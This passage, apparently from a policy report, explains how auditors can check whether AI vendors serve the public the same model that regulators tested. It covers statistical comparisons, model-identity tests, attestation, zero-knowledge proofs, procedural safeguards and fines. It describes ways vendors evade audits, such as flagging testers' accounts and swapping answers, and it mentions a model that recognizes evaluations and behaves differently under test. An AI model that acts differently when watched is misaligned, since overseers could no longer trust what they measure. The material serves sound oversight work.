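The simplest method is to open ordinary accounts without telling the company that they belong to testers. Suppose testers send 1,000 prompts to a chatbot through the official test connection and the same 1,000 through ordinary accounts. They get 20 harmful answers from the test connection and 50 from the ordinary accounts. If both led to the same system, the best estimate of its failure rate would be 70 in 2,000, or 3.5%. The standard error, which is the typical size of a gap that arises by chance, would then be:

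√(0.035 × 0.965 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0082

The actual gap is 0.03, or about 3.65 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in 4,000 comparisons. With only 100 prompts on each side and the same failure rates, the gap would be 1.15 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about a quarter of the time.

Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the result with 1,000 prompts, but the company may not have cheated. The test connection might have a stricter filter, or the ordinary accounts might use a cheaper default model. The testers should ask the company to list the settings on both sides, match them, and repeat the comparison with new prompts. If the gap disappears, a difference in settings caused it, and the official test measured a safer configuration than the public gets.

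A company can defeat this check if it identifies the testers' accounts, as Uber did with officials' accounts. Testers also risk breaking the terms of service. For the CV tool, the market surveillance authority could pose as an employer and subscribe.

Users can also donate their own records. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may treat a long-standing user differently from a new account, and only real users' data would show this. But volunteers may not be typical, and they will rarely have asked exactly the same questions as the testers. The testers can partly solve this by sending the volunteers' questions through the test connection.

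Records of real decisions are probably the best option for the CV tool. The equality body could ask the authority to take last month's CVs from several employers, resubmit them through the test connection, and compare the new scores with the recorded ones. If the tool always gives the same CV the same score, even one changed score needs an explanation, such as an update. A vendor could avoid detection by altering the records too, but that is harder if the employers keep their own copies.

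The two sources often take different information. A test connection might have a field for the applicant's sex, while the public job portal takes only a CV, so the auditor has to guess sex from the first name. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* shows that an auditor can detect deception even when some of these guesses are wrong. In its simulation, a company's model favored men, and the company hid this by changing 32% of the unfavorable answers about women on the test connection. The guesses were right for 94.2% of the names. An auditor who used 127 of 750 queries to cross-check the two sources detected the deception 70% of the time. With about 340 queries used for cross-checking, detection was almost certain.

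The auditor must get the error rate of the guesses from an outside source, such as a census. A company that supplied the rate itself could exaggerate it, which would make mismatches the company had caused look like wrong guesses.

### Statistical tests of model identity

Testers sometimes want to know whether two connections lead to the same language model. A model's answers to the same prompt can vary, so testers have to compare many answers from each connection.

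In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) asked models to continue short passages from Wikipedia and counted how often two continuations had the same token in the same position. If continuations from one source resemble each other more than they resemble those from another source, the two sources probably differ. With about ten continuations for each of about 25 prompts, the test typically had a 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization (storing a model's weights less precisely to save money). It also detected slight fine-tuning more than half the time, which matters because a developer might fine-tune a special version for a test.

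Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. The test could not show whether a provider had cut costs on purpose or made a mistake in its settings.

A provider that tries to avoid detection is harder to catch. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that programs trained to recognize a model's writing style did no better than chance at telling a quantized model from the original. Asking a model for its name was also unreliable. The test from *Model Equality Testing* became much weaker when a provider replaced only some of the answers. Log-probabilities gave stronger evidence, but many companies do not release them.

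*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses partial replacement. Testers run their own copy of the promised model and check where the service's answer ranks among that copy's answers to the same prompt. If the models match, the ranks should be evenly spread over many prompts.

Both tests did badly in a harder comparison the following year. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, accounts for honest providers choosing different settings and adding their own default instructions, which also change the answers. With thresholds adjusted for these differences, the two older tests never detected a provider that replaced 10% of 200 answers.

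The new method measures how surprising each answer would be if the promised model had written it. Harmless differences in configuration tend to shift all the scores together, so the method corrects for that shift and counts the answers that are still unusually surprising. On 26 services that were running the promised model, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. It detected the 10% replacement at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, it never detected the replacement, even with 400 requests.

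This method requires the promised model's weights, which anyone can download for some models and some regulators can demand for others. *KBF* (2026) needs only access to the developer's official service, which it compares with a reseller's. It caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller meaningful money, and raised no false alarms in 16 control tests. If testers suspect the developer itself, they cannot trust its official service as a reference. They would have to use ordinary accounts instead, and the difference between a developer's public model and a slightly adjusted one may be much smaller than the differences in that study.

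Testers also need to notice if a model changes during their work. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts on which a tiny change to a model visibly changes its answers, then keeps sending those prompts to check for changes. This costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the model's answers.

None of these tests would catch a model that recognizes evaluations by itself, because the same model is behind both connections.

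### Proving which model ran

A developer can also provide technical evidence of what it ran. The easiest to produce is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint completely. If the CV vendor gives the authority a fingerprint on the day it releases each version, the vendor cannot later pass off an edited file as the original. But the vendor could still keep the correct file in storage and use another one for real applicants.

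Secure hardware, such as the enclaves that can hide a model from its evaluators, can connect the fingerprint to a running system. In a process called remote attestation, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the program inside and signs a certificate that contains it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the certificate also includes a fresh challenge from the person checking, so the operator cannot reuse an old certificate. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the model, the test code and the test questions all run inside such hardware, which signs the results for a public registry.

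Companies have started to offer this technology to protect customers' privacy. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November that it was testing the technology. If a provider keeps its certificates in a public log, an auditor can check months later what ran on a particular day.

In the same month, attackers also exploited two weaknesses that the hardware does not protect against. At Phala, a company that sells this kind of service, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the hardware worked, but an attacker exploited a flaw in a program inside the protected machine. A certificate can correctly identify software that has many security flaws. Testers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

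A zero-knowledge proof of inference makes that trust unnecessary. It is a piece of data showing that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without disclosing them, and every later proof has to match it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

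These proofs have recently become feasible for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion parameters (weights). FlashProve works on a model with 400 billion parameters, although that model uses only about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports FlashProve's costs in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, and Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, describe two other systems that appeared in the same month.

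| System | Model size | Reported cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | About 72 times the computing of ordinary use; 17 seconds to check a proof for 1,024 tokens | Each proof covers one token by default |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | Proofs gradually reveal the weights, so it suits models that are already public |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion in its main test | 450 seconds for one proof | Checks only random samples of the computation |

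At Sable's price, proving all 30,000 conversations in the heart-drug test would cost about $1,900 and take 32 days on a single graphics chip, if each conversation had 4,096 tokens. A regulator could afford that, but a company could not prove every user's conversations at today's costs.

FlashProve and Sable also require a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, which is not how companies normally run their models. In one test, Sable's version agreed with the original on the most likely next token only 86.3% of the time. If the public uses the original, the proof covers a slightly different model from the one in use. Song's system works with the model as companies normally run it, but at its default setting a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Reducing the share that can be skipped to 10% means a proof takes about 6.6 times the computing resources.

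Checking that the public gets the same model that was tested requires more than proofs of the test answers. Ordinary users, or testers with ordinary accounts, also need to be able to ask for proofs that match the same commitment.

Even a perfect proof would only show which model was tested. The vendor could prove that the right version of the CV tool scored 1,712 applicants, but if none of them had taken a career break, the test would not reveal the tool's penalty for career breaks.

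### Procedural safeguards

The equality body can ask for several safeguards that need little or no new technology.

| Safeguard | What it needs | What it catches | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test items | New questions that the testers keep secret | Answers prepared in advance | A system that recognizes tests in general |
| Random timing | A connection that is always open | Good behavior only during an announced test | Special treatment of the testers' connection at all times |
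| Frozen version | A stored copy and its fingerprint | Changes during the test | A special version that the company froze at the start |
| Retained logs | A copy outside the company's control | Deleted or edited results | Anything the system never recorded |
| Repeat tests after updates | A duty to announce updates | A fault that returns after the test | Updates that the company doesn't announce |
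| Independent tester | Funding that the company does not control | Pressure to avoid bad findings | Honest mistakes and poor access |

When test items are hidden from the vendor, it cannot check that the testers chose them honestly. The testers can give the vendor a fingerprint of the file of CVs before the test and the file itself afterwards, so that the vendor can confirm nobody swapped the CVs after seeing the scores.

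Random timing works best when the test is repeated. Suppose the vendor switches off its career-break penalty on half of all days. A single test on a random day has a 50% chance of missing the penalty, but five tests on separate random days have about a 3% chance (0.5^5) of all missing it.

Pollution control provides good evidence for the last safeguard. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their emissions. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran a two-year experiment in which some factories got randomly assigned auditors instead. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors sometimes rechecked their work. Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when actual emissions were higher. The new auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. The experiment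 changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the change in payment alone.

A regulator could collect a fee from all vendors of high-risk AI tools and assign testers from a list. Both it and the AI Office might struggle to find independent testers for the most advanced models.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

Under Article 99 of the AI Act, a company that gives a national authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower figure applies. For developers of general-purpose models, Article 101 sets the maximum at €15 million or 3% of turnover, and the same maximum applies if they refuse to give the AI Office access to a model. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 1% of turnover for misleading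 a regulator and up to 6% for breaching the Act's main duties, including the duty to give data to vetted researchers.

Article 99 covers answers to market surveillance authorities but does not mention equality bodies. The July 2026 amendment may help close this gap, because requests for documents now go through the market surveillance authority. The Act does not say whether answers from a specially prepared version of a tool count as "misleading information". They probably should, since the vendor presents them as the behavior of its real product.

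These fines may be too small to deter cheating. Suppose the CV vendor has annual sales of €200 million and would lose contracts worth €40 million if its tool failed the test. The maximum fine for misleading the authority is €7.5 million. If the vendor cheats and gets caught, it loses both amounts, so on money alone, cheating would pay unless the chance of getting caught were above 84% (40 / 47.5). Doubling the fine would lower that threshold only to 73%. Larger companies can face the same temptation. By Meta's own estimate, verifying all its advertisers could have cost it several times the 1% maximum for misleading a regulator.

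The calculation leaves out lawsuits, lost reputation and the risk of prosecution, all of which may worry managers more than the fine. But it shows that a fine of this size deters deception only if a regulator is likely to discover it.

Employees are often best placed to reveal that the tested system differs from the one in use, as they did at Uber. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects staff, contractors and former employees from retaliation such as dismissal, and a confidentiality agreement cannot remove that protection. But it covers only certain areas of EU law, which do not include equality law. Unless national law gives wider protection, an engineer at the CV vendor would be safer reporting that the company misled an authority than reporting only that the tool discriminates. Whistleblowers also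 cannot help if nobody at the company knows that the model behaves differently in tests.

### The burden of surprise tests

Developers can reasonably object that surprise tests burden live services. Thousands of automated questions may look like an attack, and the company's security staff could spend a night investigating them. Invented job applications would waste recruiters' time and might push a real applicant off a shortlist. Tests of an AI agent that can send emails or make purchases could affect people who never agreed to take part.

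The number of test questions is rarely a serious problem. A chatbot with a million conversations a day has about 30 million a month, so a test of 30,000 conversations over a month would add 0.1% to its traffic. A small vendor has less spare capacity, but the CV test needs only 1,712 scores.

The other problems require limits on how testers work. The regulator could announce a three-month window without naming the day, cap the number of questions per hour, and give one senior security officer at the company a sealed contact number to call if the traffic looks dangerous. For the CV tool, the employer could remove the invented applicants after the tool has scored them and before a recruiter sees them. The employer must keep the label that identifies them to itself, because a vendor that could read it would know which scores to change.

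Tests of agents that act in the real world, or of dangerous capabilities, should mostly take place on a separate copy of the system. The regulator can then check that the copy matches the live service by sending the live service a few harmless questions.
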